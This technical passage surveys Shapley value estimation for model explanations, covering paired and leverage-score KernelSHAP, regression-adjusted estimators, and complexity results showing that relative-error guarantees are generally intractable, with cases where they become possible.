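The SHAP library's version of KernelSHAP also evaluates the complement of every coalition it draws. This helps because of a symmetry in the Shapley value. Any value function splits into an odd and an even part:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(N\setminus S)}{2}$$

If S is the set of features that come before i in an ordering, the features outside S ∪ {i} come before i in the reverse ordering. The marginal contributions of i to the even part in these two orderings cancel, so the Shapley values depend only on the odd part. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, prove that regression on paired samples fits the two parts separately, so the even part doesn't affect the estimate. This holds for KernelSHAP because the constraint fixes the sum of the predictions for S and its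 complement, whatever the coefficients, so only the difference v(S) − v(N∖S) can influence the fit.

If features interact only two at a time, the odd part is exactly additive. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that paired KernelSHAP then returns the exact Shapley values from any n − 1 linearly independent coalitions and their complements. The conference classifier has interactions among three features, so pairing does not eliminate the misfit, but it reduces it from 127/4096 to 6/4096.

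When v is a sum of parts that share no features, permutation sampling gives each part the correct total from a single ordering, an advantage that KernelSHAP lacks even with pairing. In a five-feature example from Mayer and Wüthrich, one ordering and its reverse gave the exact value of −0.815 for a feature in a simple two-feature part, while paired KernelSHAP with 100 draws gave −0.859.

### Leverage SHAP

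KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are a heuristic. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Christopher Musco and R. Teal Witter replaced them with probabilities based on leverage scores and proved an error bound. In a least-squares problem, an equation's leverage score measures how strongly that equation alone can influence the fit. Computing these scores normally requires the whole system, which here has 2ⁿ − 2 equations, but Musco and Witter found a closed form.

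Once the constraint has been used to eliminate the common shift, the equation for a coalition S of size s has as its coefficients the vector √w(s)·(1_S − s/n), where 1_S is 1 for features in S and 0 for the others. The squared length of this vector is w(s)s(n − s)/n. The equations together cover every direction that the constraint allows equally, with total strength 1/n, so the leverage score is n times the squared length:

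$$\ell_S=w(s)\,s\,(n-s)=\binom{n}{s}^{-1}$$

The leverage scores of all coalitions of a given size add up to 1. Leverage sampling therefore draws a size uniformly from 1 to n − 1, then a coalition of that size uniformly at random. With 100 features, about 20% of KernelSHAP's samples are coalitions of size 1 or 99, compared with about 2% under leverage sampling.

The full algorithm, Leverage SHAP, samples complementary pairs of coalitions without repetition. It includes each pair with probability min(1, 2c/C(n, s)), where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of size s, and divides the pair's weight in the regression by that probability. It chooses c so that the expected number of evaluations is m. With 100 features and 1,000 evaluations, it samples about 10 coalitions of each size. With 20,000 evaluations, it samples all the coalitions of sizes 1 and 99 and about 204 of each other size.

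Theorem 1.1 of Musco and Witter concerns the weighted squared error over all coalitions, including those the algorithm never evaluated. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates bring this error within a factor of 1 + ε of its minimum R, using

$$m=O\!\left(n\log\frac n\delta+\frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}\right)$$

evaluations. In this theorem ε is a fraction of the misfit, not a distance in the units of the model's output.

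A bound on the estimates themselves follows from geometry. The true Shapley values minimize the weighted squared error, and for any other vector φ̂ that satisfies the constraint, the weighted squared error exceeds the minimum by exactly ‖φ̂ − φ‖²/n, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An excess of at most εR therefore means that ‖φ̂ − φ‖² ≤ εnR. Corollary 4.1 expresses this relative to the length of φ:

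$$\|\hat\varphi-\varphi\|^2\le\varepsilon\gamma\,\|\varphi\|^2,\qquad \gamma=\frac{nR}{\|\varphi\|^2-\bigl(v(N)-v(\varnothing)\bigr)^2/n}$$

γ compares what the additive function misses with what it explains beyond an equal split among the features. For the conference classifier, γ is 127/144, or about 0.88. Leverage SHAP samples in pairs, so it returns the same estimates for v as for the odd part of v. The corollary therefore also holds with the γ of the odd part, which is 1/24. With ε = 0.1, the error is then at most 6.5% of the length of φ.

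Nobody can know γ in advance, because R is a sum over all coalitions, and evaluating them all would be enough to compute the exact Shapley values. Musco and Witter calculated γ for small models. Its median was 0.30 for the California housing data (8 features), 0.32 for Diabetes (10) and 0.40 for Adult income (12). For each dataset, three quarters of the inputs had a γ below 0.73. When they constructed value functions with a chosen γ, the errors of KernelSHAP, its optimized version and Leverage SHAP all rose with γ. Larger models could have larger values, and γ has no upper limit. It is about 10²⁹ for the 100-feature game in which only one coalition of 50 features has a nonzero value.

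The failure probability δ enters as 1/δ because the last step of the proof uses Markov's inequality. Reducing the chance of failure from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the second term by 50, whereas for permutation sampling with 20 features, the same change raises the required number of samples by less than 60%.

### A bound for KernelSHAP and a choice of sampling distributions

Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, proved the first finite-sample bound for KernelSHAP and presented it at the NeurIPS conference eight years after the method appeared. Their Theorem 2.2 covers any sampling distribution. Let p_S be the probability of drawing S, let r(S) be the error of the best additive prediction at S, and let a_S = ℓ_S/p_S. The length of the error vector is below t, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

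$$m=O\!\left(\frac{n}{\delta t^2}\sum_S a_S\,w(|S|)\,r(S)^2+\max_S a_S\,\log\frac n\delta\right)$$

evaluations. The factor a_S is the price of misfit at S. A distribution that rarely draws a coalition with high leverage has a large a_S there. Chen and colleagues compare KernelSHAP's distribution, the leverage distribution, and a modified one that takes the geometric mean of the two. For 100 features, the factors are:

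| Sampling distribution | Probability of size s proportional to | Share of draws at sizes 1 and 99 | a_S at sizes 1 and 99 | a_S at size 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1/(s(n − s)) | 20% | 10 | 259 |
| Modified | 1/√(s(n − s)) | 7% | 28 | 142 |
| Leverage | 1 | 2% | 99 | 99 |

KernelSHAP's bound is about ten times better than that of leverage sampling if the additive function fits poorly mainly on single features and their complements, but 2.6 times worse if the poor fit is on middle-sized coalitions. As n grows, KernelSHAP's possible advantage increases like n/log n, and its disadvantage only like log n. The modified distribution's bound is never worse than the leverage distribution's by more than a constant factor, and it can be better by a factor of √n.

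The theorem does not identify a best distribution, because r(S) depends on the model. In tests on tree models, Chen and colleagues found that the three performed comparably, with leverage sampling slightly ahead. They acknowledge that their bounds "cannot be instantiated by the user", for the same reason that γ is unknown.

### Guarantees that need only the output range

A known output range gives a worst-case bound on the unknown misfit R. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, an equal split among the features predicts every v(S) with an error of at most 1. The weights w(|S|) add up to 2Hₙ₋₁/n over all coalitions, where Hₙ₋₁ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1). R is therefore at most 2Hₙ₋₁/n, and the squared error of Leverage SHAP is at most 2εHₙ₋₁. Keeping the length of the error vector below t then takes on the order of n log n/(δt²) evaluations.

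Li and colleagues obtain a better worst-case bound from an estimator that solves no regression. It replaces the exact sum over coalitions in the formula for xᵢ by a weighted average over sampled ones, an approach known as unbiased KernelSHAP. Their bounds for the KernelSHAP and leverage distributions carry a factor of log n that the modified distribution avoids. For the modified distribution and outputs between −C and C, Theorem 3.1 gives an explicit requirement,

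$$m\ge\frac{4nD^*C^2}{t^2}\ln\frac2\delta,\qquad D^*=\Bigl(\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{\sqrt{s(n-s)}}\Bigr)^2<\pi^2$$

Subtracting 1/2 from the outputs of a model that lie between 0 and 1 leaves its Shapley values unchanged and gives C = 1/2. Adalina subtracts a running average instead, and its guarantee has 36 in place of 4 and 4/δ in place of 2/δ. Its actual error is usually smaller than when subtracting the fixed value, but the dependence between the running average and the sample makes the proven bound looser.

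Consider 100 features, outputs between 0 and 1, a failure probability of 5% and an error vector no longer than 0.1, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.01 per feature. The proven requirements are:

| Method | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Unbiased KernelSHAP, modified distribution, constant 1/2 | 300,000 |
| Adalina | 3.2 million |
| Permutation sampling, Hoeffding's inequality | 16.6 million |
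| Leverage SHAP, with the constants from its proof | 33 million |

In benchmarks, the order is nearly the reverse. Chen and colleagues found that regression estimators generally beat averaging estimators with the same number of evaluations. Regression has smaller error when an additive function fits the model well, which a worst-case bound doesn't reflect. Even among averaging estimators, Li and colleagues report that unbiased KernelSHAP can be much more accurate than Adalina for Shapley values. Unbiased KernelSHAP subtracts a multiple of the coalition's size instead of a constant, and this multiple is often closer to v.

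### Measured errors, and what they mean for one feature

Musco and Witter measured errors on boosted-tree models, for which the TreeSHAP algorithm supplies exact values. The table gives the mean of ‖φ̂ − φ‖²/‖φ‖² over 100 runs with 10n evaluations:

| Estimator | California (8 features) | Adult (12) | NHANES (79) | Communities (101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.0300 | 0.0596 | 0.0542 | 0.118 |
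| KernelSHAP, paired | 0.0007 | 0.0064 | 0.0077 | 0.0257 |
| KernelSHAP, optimized (SHAP library) | 0.0030 | 0.0104 | 0.0071 | 0.0231 |
| Permutation sampling (SHAP library) | 0.0013 | 0.0132 | 0.0057 | 0.0291 |
| Leverage SHAP, unpaired | 0.0124 | 0.0425 | 0.0332 | 0.0672 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.0002 | 0.0042 | 0.0051 | 0.0139 |

Pairing accounts for most of the improvement. On the Communities data, it reduces KernelSHAP's error by a factor of 4.6 and Leverage SHAP's by 4.8, while switching from KernelSHAP to leverage sampling without pairs reduces it by a factor of only 1.8. Across all data sets and budgets where sampling was not exhaustive, Leverage SHAP had on average half the error of the optimized KernelSHAP.

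These errors are squared, which makes the estimates look more accurate than they are. On the Communities data, Leverage SHAP's squared error is 0.0139. The square root is about 0.12, so the error vector is roughly 12% as long as the vector of Shapley values. The figure is 15% for the optimized KernelSHAP and 34% for the plain version.

An error of 12% in the whole vector can also be a much larger percentage error in a single feature. Suppose all 101 Shapley values had the same magnitude. The length of the vector would be about ten times that magnitude, so 12% of the length would be about 1.2 times the magnitude. The errors must add up to zero, because the estimates and the true values have the same total. But one feature could still be off by nearly 1.2 times the magnitude, enough to give its estimate the wrong sign, while each of the other 100 was off by only about 1%. The percentage error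 can be even larger for features with small Shapley values, because an error that is negligible relative to the length of the vector can be many times the feature's own value. Corollary 4.1 and Theorem 2.2 limit the absolute error of each feature, since no entry of a vector can exceed its length, but they don't bound any feature's percentage error.

The proof and the benchmarks also concern slightly different algorithms. The released code for Leverage SHAP fixes the number of coalitions of each size in advance instead of drawing it at random, so that it uses exactly m evaluations. This makes the draws dependent, and Musco and Witter say that their analysis, as written, does not cover this version, although they believe the guarantee still holds. They also tested a variant that draws the number of coalitions of each size at random, and its error on the Communities data was nearly the same,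 at 0.0140. On the two largest data sets, even this variant differs from the algorithm in the theorem, because the number of coalitions exceeds the code's integer range and the code uses an approximation instead.

### Replacing the additive function

The error of a regression estimator comes from the part of v that an additive function misses, so a more flexible function should lower it. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit any function f whose exact Shapley values are easy to compute, such as an ensemble of decision trees. Because Shapley values are linear in the value function,

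$$\varphi_i(v)=\varphi_i(f)+\varphi_i(v-f)$$

The method computes the first term exactly and estimates the second by sampling, which corrects for errors in f. The variance depends on the squared difference between v and f rather than on the squared size of v. Using the same coalitions to fit f and to correct it biases the estimate, because f is unusually accurate on the coalitions it was fitted to. The method therefore splits the sample into k parts, uses each part to correct a function fitted to the others, and averages the results. If f is additive and the sample is not split, the correction is zero and the method is identical to Leverage SHAP.

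With 40n evaluations, the mean relative squared error over eight data sets was 0.00014 for the tree version, 0.00046 for Leverage SHAP, 0.00088 for KernelSHAP and 0.00148 for permutation sampling. However, the models explained on data sets with 30 or more features were random forests, which trees can approximate especially well. On the Communities data, the error of Leverage SHAP was 0.000065, over 200 times lower than in the earlier benchmark. The earlier benchmark used a quarter as many evaluations, but that would explain only about a factor of four. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from explaining a random forest instead of boosted trees, so a benchmark error does not carry over to another model, even on the same data.

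Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* that the mean squared error of KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP, stratified SVARM and the regression-adjusted methods is, to first order, V/m, where V is the variance of the weighted difference between v and a simpler function h. In regression adjustment the user chooses h. In KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP it is the best additive fit, and in stratified SVARM it comes from the averages within each stratum. The choices of which coalitions to sample and which h to subtract therefore determine the leading error. Liu and colleagues propose an estimator, EASE, that uses a pilot sample to choose the sampling distribution and then fits h to minimize V. EASE had lower errors than existing estimators in their experiments.

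The first-order formula is reliable only when the remaining error terms are small. For bounded value functions, Liu and colleagues prove that on the order of n log⁴n evaluations are enough for KernelSHAP and n log²n for Leverage SHAP. With 100 features, these are about 45,000 and 2,100 evaluations, ignoring constants, while a budget of 10n is 1,000.

OddSHAP, the estimator of Fumagalli and colleagues, also uses the symmetry behind paired sampling. It fits trees to the sampled values to find the most important interactions among odd numbers of features, then runs a regression on only those terms. In a benchmark with about 100n evaluations on eight value functions, OddSHAP had the best average rank of 11 methods, at 1.5, followed by regression adjustment at 2.6 and Leverage SHAP at 3.3. Its mean squared error on the 101-feature crime data was 0.13, compared with 0.56 for regression adjustment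 and 0.75 for Leverage SHAP, but regression adjustment was slightly better on the text and image models. OddSHAP is consistent, meaning that its estimates become exact as the sample approaches all 2ⁿ coalitions.

Witter and colleagues prove that, for regression adjustment with m ≥ k²n/(εδ) evaluations, the squared error is at most ε times a weighted squared difference between v and the worst of the k fitted functions, with probability at least 1 − δ. Their experiments use k = 10 and m = 40n, so at δ = 0.05 the theorem applies only for ε ≥ 50.

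## Why relative error cannot be guaranteed in general

Sampling and regression bound the error of an estimate in the units of the model's output. A reader may instead want every Shapley value to be correct to within 10% of its own size. For general models, no efficient algorithm can guarantee 10%, or even 99%, unless NP = RP. Such a guarantee requires distinguishing a Shapley value of zero from an extremely small one, which can require a search through exponentially many coalitions.

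### A game with one secret coalition

Take a game with 30 features in which v(T) = 1 for one secret coalition T of 15 features, and v(S) = 0 for every other coalition. A feature in T changes the value only when it joins the other 14 members, which raises v from 0 to 1. A feature outside T changes it only when it joins all 15 members, which lowers v from 1 to 0. Both events have the same Shapley weight, so

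$$\varphi_i=\pm\frac{14!\,15!}{30!}=\pm\frac{1}{15\binom{30}{15}}\approx\pm4.3\times10^{-10}$$

with a plus sign for the members of T and a minus sign for the rest. The values add up to zero, as efficiency requires.

An algorithm that returns 0 for every feature has an additive error of 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below any tolerance a user would ask for, but its relative error is 100% on all 30 features.

To do better, the algorithm has to find T. Until it evaluates T, every answer it receives is 0, just as in the empty game, where v is 0 everywhere. But a relative guarantee requires an estimate of exactly 0 in the empty game and a nonzero estimate in the secret-coalition game. There are 155,117,520 coalitions of 15 features, so if T is chosen from them at random, q evaluations include it with probability at most q/155,117,520. An algorithm that succeeds with probability 3/4 on every game may give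 a nonzero estimate in the empty game at most a quarter of the time, so it must find T at least half the time, which takes at least about 77.6 million evaluations.

This bound needs no unproved assumption, so it would hold even if P = NP, but it covers only algorithms that treat v as a black box.

### Why the regression bounds still hold

The error bound for Leverage SHAP is consistent with this, even though it limits the length of the error vector relative to the length of φ. The bound includes a factor γ, which is very large here because an additive function captures almost none of the value function.

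To calculate it, consider the additive function that predicts 0 for every coalition. It is wrong only at T, so its weighted squared error is w(15) = 1/(225·C(30,15)). This exceeds the minimum R by ‖φ‖²/30, the squared distance from φ divided by n, which equals φᵢ² because all 30 values have the same size. Therefore

$$R=\frac{1}{225\binom{30}{15}}-\frac{1}{225\binom{30}{15}^2},\qquad \gamma=\frac{30R}{\|\varphi\|^2}=\frac{R}{\varphi_i^2}=\binom{30}{15}-1$$

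or 155,117,519. The squared error of Leverage SHAP is at most εγ‖φ‖², so the theorem promises an improvement on the all-zero answer only if ε is below 1/γ, about 6.4 × 10⁻⁹. The term n/(εδ) in the required number of evaluations then exceeds 4.6 billion, even before any constant factor, while the game has only 1.07 billion coalitions in total.

In the units of v, the same theorem gives a strong guarantee. Even with ε = 1, it limits the length of the error vector to √(30R), or about 0.00003. That is negligible next to an output of 1, but 12,000 times the length of φ. With 300 evaluations, Leverage SHAP would return 0 for every feature in all but about one run in 15 million, because it samples only about ten coalitions of size 15.

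### When the algorithm can read the model

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* argues in an appendix that reading a model's weights to avoid a search doesn't help in general. If v is a logical circuit that accepts either no coalition or exactly one, then a multiplicative approximation of its Shapley values reveals which case holds, and deciding whether a circuit accepts anything is NP-complete.

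The argument is a sketch, and it skips a step. A circuit may accept many coalitions and still give every feature a Shapley value of zero, as a circuit that accepts everything does. A 1986 theorem by Valiant and Vazirani supplies the missing step. Their randomized procedure keeps unsatisfiable formulas unsatisfiable, and it turns a satisfiable formula into one with a single solution often enough for the argument to work. Musco and Witter conclude that it is unreasonable to ask for a multiplicative approximation of each value, and they recommend approximating the regression's objective instead.

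Arenas and colleagues give a complete proof for DNF formulas, a much simpler class of models. They take a DNF formula F over n yes-or-no variables, add a new variable x, and explain the output of "F or x" for an input with x = 1, under the uniform distribution. Their Proposition 8 relies on the fact that x has a Shapley value of zero exactly when F is always true.

Once x is known to be 1, "F or x" is true whatever the other variables are, so the marginal contribution of x to a coalition S is 1 − v(S), which is never negative. If F is always true, v(S) is 1 for every S, so every contribution and the Shapley value are 0. If F is false on at least one input, "F or x" is false on that input with x = 0, so v(∅) is less than 1 and x makes a positive contribution to the empty coalition. That coalition has weight 1/(n + 1), so the Shapley value is positive.

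A relative guarantee with any ε below 1 requires an estimate of 0 in the first case and a positive estimate in the second. An algorithm with such a guarantee would therefore decide whether F is always true, with an error probability of at most 1/4. This problem is coNP-complete, because F is always true exactly when its negation has no satisfying assignment.

The algorithm would also decide satisfiability with a small error probability, but this doesn't yet give NP = RP, because the algorithm might err in both directions and RP allows no false "yes". We can remove the false "yes" answers by using the algorithm to construct a solution. We set the first variable to 0, run the algorithm on the remaining formula, switch the variable to 1 if the answer is "no", and continue with the next variable. At the end, we check the complete assignment and answer "yes" only if it satisfies the formula.

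The values in the two cases can be extremely close. If F has 99 variables and is false only when all of them are 0, the value of x for the all-ones input is 1/(100 × 2¹⁰⁰), or about 8 × 10⁻³³. Permutation sampling would return an estimate near zero, which would satisfy any practical additive guarantee but would not show whether F is always true.

The proof also works with the baseline rule instead of the uniform distribution. With the all-ones input and the all-zeros reference, the contribution of x to S is 1 minus the value of F when exactly the variables in S are 1. Every input of F corresponds to some coalition S, so x again has a Shapley value of zero exactly when F is always true.

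### Monotone formulas and cliques

Theorem 9 of Arenas and colleagues shows that a relative guarantee can be intractable even when the value to estimate is positive, as it always is in the hard cases that the proof constructs. This answers a possible objection to Proposition 8, that it exploits a technicality, since a relative guarantee allows no error when the true value is zero. Theorem 9 concerns formulas without negation and with at most two variables per term, such as "a and b, or b and c". Checking whether such a formula is always true is trivial, since it is false when every variable is 0.

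The proof encodes a graph problem about cliques, which are sets of nodes in which every two are connected. The empty set and single nodes count as cliques. Given a graph G with n nodes, the proof introduces one variable per node and defines θ(G) as the formula that is true when the variables of at least one unconnected pair of nodes are both 1. Each assignment selects the nodes whose variables are 1, and θ(G) is false exactly when those nodes form a clique.

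Now explain "θ(G) or x" for the all-ones input under the uniform distribution. The contribution of x to a coalition S is the probability that the formula would be false without knowledge of x. For that, x must be 0, which has probability 1/2, and a random choice among the remaining nodes must extend S to a clique. This gives

$$\varphi_x=\frac{1}{2(n+1)}\sum_{k=0}^{n}\frac{1}{\binom nk}\sum_{|S|=k}\frac{\#\text{CLIQUE}(G,S)}{2^{\,n-k}}$$

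where #CLIQUE(G, S) is the number of cliques that contain S. If G has three nodes a, b and c, and connects only a and b, then θ(G) is "a and c, or b and c". The graph has five cliques, and φₓ = 29/192, or about 0.15. The value is positive for every graph, because the empty set is always a clique.

The Shapley value of x is thus a weighted count of cliques. The size of a graph's largest clique is hard to determine, even approximately. The PCP theorem, a central result on the hardness of approximation, implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs that have a clique of m nodes from graphs in which no clique has more than m/3 nodes. Counting cliques does not immediately distinguish these graphs. Every subset of a large clique is also a clique, but many small cliques elsewhere can outnumber these subsets.

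Arenas and colleagues therefore amplify the graph by replacing each node with r copies. They connect all copies of the same node to each other, and connect copies of different nodes whenever the original nodes were connected. A clique with ℓ nodes in G then corresponds to (2ʳ − 1)^ℓ cliques in the new graph, one for each way of choosing at least one copy of each of its nodes. This number grows much faster with r for larger cliques than for smaller ones.

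If G has a clique of m nodes, that clique and its subsets alone produce 2^(mr) cliques. If no clique of G has more than m/3 nodes, then G has at most 2ⁿ cliques, and together they produce at most 2^(n + mr/3). In terms of the Shapley value of x in the amplified graph, the bounds are:

| Graph G | Bound on φₓ | For n = 10, m = 6, r = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Has a clique of m nodes | at least 2^(mr) / ((nr + 1) · 2^(nr+1)) | at least 1.9 × 10⁻¹²⁴ |
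| No clique larger than m/3 | at most 2^(2mr/3 + n) / 2^(nr+1) | at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁸ |

The exponent in the second row contains 2mr/3 instead of mr/3 because φₓ also includes the terms for nonempty coalitions S. When k nodes of a clique are already known, k fewer nodes have to be chosen correctly at random, which can make a clique up to 2ᵏ times as likely. The proof therefore requires clique sizes that differ by a factor of more than two, and a factor of three is enough.

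With r = n², the ratio between the two bounds is at least 2^(mn²/3 − n)/(n³ + 1), which exceeds any constant once n is large enough. An estimate with relative error ε lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the true value. For large enough graphs, the ranges for the two cases do not overlap, so we can tell from the estimate which kind of graph G is. Exhaustive search handles the finitely many smaller graphs. The formula has only n³ + 1 variables, so the whole procedure runs in polynomial time, and a relative guarantee for any fixed ε below 1 would again imply NP = RP. Because the ratio grows without limit, the same argument applies to estimates that are correct only to within a factor of a million.

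Corollary 10 extends the result to related formulas. Swapping 0 and 1 in every variable and in the input leaves the Shapley values unchanged, and negating the formula reverses their signs, so neither operation affects relative error. The result therefore also holds for a list of rules of the form "not both a and b". Such a list is a special case of a Horn formula, and satisfiability is easy to decide for Horn formulas.

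### Why counting accepted inputs is easier

The efficiency property links Shapley values closely to the number of accepted inputs, but the FPRAS for counting the accepted inputs of a DNF formula does not carry over to Shapley values. That method, by Karp and colleagues, uses sampling but does not depend on finding rare events. It picks a term with probability proportional to the number of inputs that satisfy it, draws a random input satisfying that term, and records whether the term is the first in the list that the input satisfies. The fraction of samples where it is the first, multiplied by the sum of the counts for all terms, estimates the number of accepted inputs. In the conference classifier, four of the 16 possible papers satisfy "guidelines and theoretical result", and two satisfy "guidelines, framework and applications". One paper satisfies both, so the expected fraction is 5/6,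 and the expected estimate is 6 × 5/6 = 5. With t terms the expected fraction is at least 1/t, so a number of samples proportional to t/ε² is enough for a relative error of ε.

The Shapley value of x in "F or x" depends on the inputs that F rejects. If F rejects only a fraction 10⁻³⁰ of its inputs, an estimate of the accepted fraction can be correct to within 0.01% and still be too coarse to determine the rejected fraction. Subtracting the estimate from 1 keeps its absolute error, which can be arbitrarily large relative to the rejected fraction. The sampling trick doesn't work for rejected inputs either, because they must violate every term, and no simple procedure generates such inputs.

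### Neural networks and tree ensembles

A small neural network can compute any DNF formula exactly on inputs of 0 and 1. It uses ReLU neurons, which output ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For the term "a and b", the neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 1 if both variables are 1 and 0 otherwise. For a term with p plain variables and any number of negated ones, the neuron adds the plain variables, subtracts the negated ones and subtracts p − 1. One further neuron combines the outputs t₁, t₂, … of the terms:

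$$F=1-\text{ReLU}\bigl(1-t_1-t_2-\cdots\bigr)$$

The conference classifier needs three neurons: t₁ = ReLU(fg + dtr − 1), t₂ = ReLU(fg + nf + na − 2), and the one that combines them. Both hardness results therefore apply to ReLU networks with two hidden layers, and since all the connection weights are 1 or −1, they don't depend on high numerical precision. Without the last neuron, the network would output the number of satisfied terms. Its Shapley values would be easy to compute exactly, because one could compute them for each term and add the results.

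A random forest can represent the same formulas. Each of the t terms becomes a small decision tree that votes "yes" when the term is true, and another t − 1 trees always vote "yes". The majority of the 2t − 1 votes is then "yes" exactly when at least one term is true. The difficulty comes from the voting, as it does in the exact-computation results of Marzouk and colleagues. For ensembles that add up scores, exact values can be computed in polynomial time, and these satisfy any relative error guarantee.

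For baseline values, even a single threshold is enough to make relative error hard to guarantee. In a weighted voting game, a coalition has the value 1 if its members' weights reach a quota q, and 0 otherwise. Chan, Kuang and Xue (2025), in *Game-Theoretically Secure Distributed Protocols for Fair Allocation in Coalitional Games*, cite a proof by Elkind and colleagues that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given player's Shapley value in such a game is zero. If a player of weight 1 joins players whose integer weights add up to 2A, and the quota is A + 1, the added player makes a difference only to a coalition whose weights add up to exactly A. Its Shapley value is therefore positive exactly when the other players can be split into two groups of equal weight, and deciding whether they can is the NP-complete partition problem.

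If the weights are integers and s is a coalition's total weight, ReLU(s − q + 1) − ReLU(s − q) is 1 when s reaches the quota q and 0 otherwise, so a network with two hidden neurons computes the weighted voting game. This kind of hardness requires weights with many digits. If the weights are small integers, dynamic programming can compute the exact Shapley values in polynomial time by counting the coalitions of each size and total weight.

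### What the hardness results leave possible

These are worst-case results. They rule out an algorithm that meets a relative guarantee on every formula or network of a certain kind, but they don't show that the Shapley values of any particular trained model are hard to approximate. The hard cases are formulas built from graphs or logical puzzles, and nobody knows how often trained models resemble them. The results for algorithms that can read the model also assume NP ≠ RP, unlike the bound for black-box algorithms.

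The values in the constructions are also too small to matter to readers of an explanation. Ordinary sampling can achieve a weaker guarantee that ignores tiny values. If the additive error is at most ετ, the relative error is at most ε for every Shapley value of magnitude at least τ. For 20 features, outputs between 0 and 1, and a failure probability of 5%, permutation sampling needs about 13.4 million orderings to estimate every value of magnitude 0.01 or more to within 10%. When an estimate's magnitude is close to 0.01, the user cannot tell whether the true magnitude is above that threshold.

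An algorithm can also keep sampling until its error bound is small enough relative to the estimate φ̂ to guarantee a relative error. If the error is at most h, the relative error is at most ε once h is no larger than ε|φ̂|/(1 + ε), which for ε = 10% is one eleventh of the estimate. Because the algorithm checks this condition repeatedly, it must divide the allowed failure probability among the checks. The procedure stops for every feature with a nonzero value, but it takes longer as the value shrinks, and it never stops for a feature whose value is exactly zero. While it is still running, an analyst can't tell whether the value is small or zero.

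### A known lower bound on nonzero values

Relative error can be guaranteed when the game is known to have no tiny nonzero Shapley values. Suppose every Shapley value is either zero or at least τ in magnitude, and ε is below 1/2. An algorithm can then estimate each value with an additive error of at most ετ and round estimates to zero if their magnitude is at most ετ. The result is exact for features whose value is zero and has a relative error of at most ε for all others.

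Bertossi and colleagues describe a class of such games in databases. The players are the facts in a database, and v(S) is 1 if the facts in S satisfy a query and 0 otherwise. A query has the gap property if every nonzero Shapley value is at least 1 over some polynomial in the number of facts. Every query that is satisfied by any one of several fixed patterns of facts has this property. If each pattern contains at most k facts, then a fact that can change the query's result also changes it when it arrives right after some set of at most k − 1 others. For fixed k, the probability that exactly those facts arrive before it is at least 1 over a polynomial in the number of facts.

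The same reasoning applies to violations of a rule such as "each employee has one department". Let v be 1 if the facts in a coalition break the rule and 0 otherwise. It takes two facts to break the rule, so any fact f with a nonzero Shapley value conflicts with some fact g. In every ordering that begins with g and then f, f contributes 1. With n facts, the Shapley value of f is therefore at least 1/(n(n − 1)), which is 1/9,900 for 100 facts.

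A polynomial bound can still mean a lot of work. For these 100 facts, a relative error of 10% and a failure probability of 5%, Hoeffding's inequality requires 41 billion orderings, because it uses only the tiny additive tolerance of 1/99,000. Fortunately, the contributions in this game are never negative, which allows a better bound. Chan and colleagues define the max-to-mean ratio Γ as a player's largest marginal contribution divided by its Shapley value, taking the largest such ratio over all players. If contributions are never negative, the Chernoff bound shows that

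$$m\ \ge\ \frac{3\Gamma}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

orderings give all n values a relative error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. (Chan and colleagues want to protect a player from being underpaid, so they need only the bound against underestimates, which has 2 in place of 3 and ln(1/δ) for a single player.) In the database example Γ is at most 9,900, and 25 million orderings are enough.

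Some queries lack the gap property. One example is whether a path of any length connects two nodes in a graph, because a fact may matter only at the end of a very long chain. Bertossi and colleagues report that, under standard complexity assumptions, queries about paths that match a pattern have a relative FPRAS if and only if the pattern allows only finitely many sequences of labels.

The formulas in Theorem 9 also have patterns of at most two facts, but they allow no relative guarantee because of the filling rule. In a database, a fact outside the coalition is absent, which corresponds to the baseline rule with an all-zeros reference. Under that rule, if the input to a monotone formula with two variables per term is all ones, every nonzero value is at least 1/(n(n − 1)), so sampling gives a relative guarantee. Under the uniform distribution, the missing variables take random values, and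 a variable such as x matters only if no other term becomes true, which can be exponentially unlikely. The same formula and input can therefore allow a relative guarantee under one value function but not under another.

### Supermodular games

Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games*, prove a positive result for monotone supermodular games, a large class that need not have the gap property. A game is supermodular if a player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows, and monotone if no marginal contribution is negative. In machine learning, a model that predicts the exponential of a sum, such as Poisson regression, gives such a game if every feature of the input raises the prediction above that of the reference.

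In such a game, a player makes its largest contribution when it joins last. It joins last in 1/n of the orderings, and its other contributions are not negative, so its Shapley value is at least 1/n of its largest contribution. Γ is therefore at most n, however small the Shapley value is. Γ equals n in a game whose value is 1 for the full set of features and 0 for every other set.

Liben-Nowell and colleagues combined this observation with Chebyshev's inequality to obtain a relative FPRAS that needs n(n − 1)/(δε²) orderings. They later reported an error in their proof and referred readers to a correct proof of a version of the theorem in Maleki's 2015 doctoral thesis. Chan and colleagues replaced Chebyshev's inequality with the Chernoff bound. For 20 features, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, this reduced the number of orderings from 760,000 to about 40,000.

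Γ can be much smaller than n. Chan and colleagues consider games in which v(S) is the total weight of the groups contained in S. In these games, Γ is at most the size of the largest group. They built one such game from a database of scientific publications, with each paper's authors as a group. For a researcher with 13 collaborators and eight publications, Γ was about 3.2, no matter how many unrelated researchers they added.

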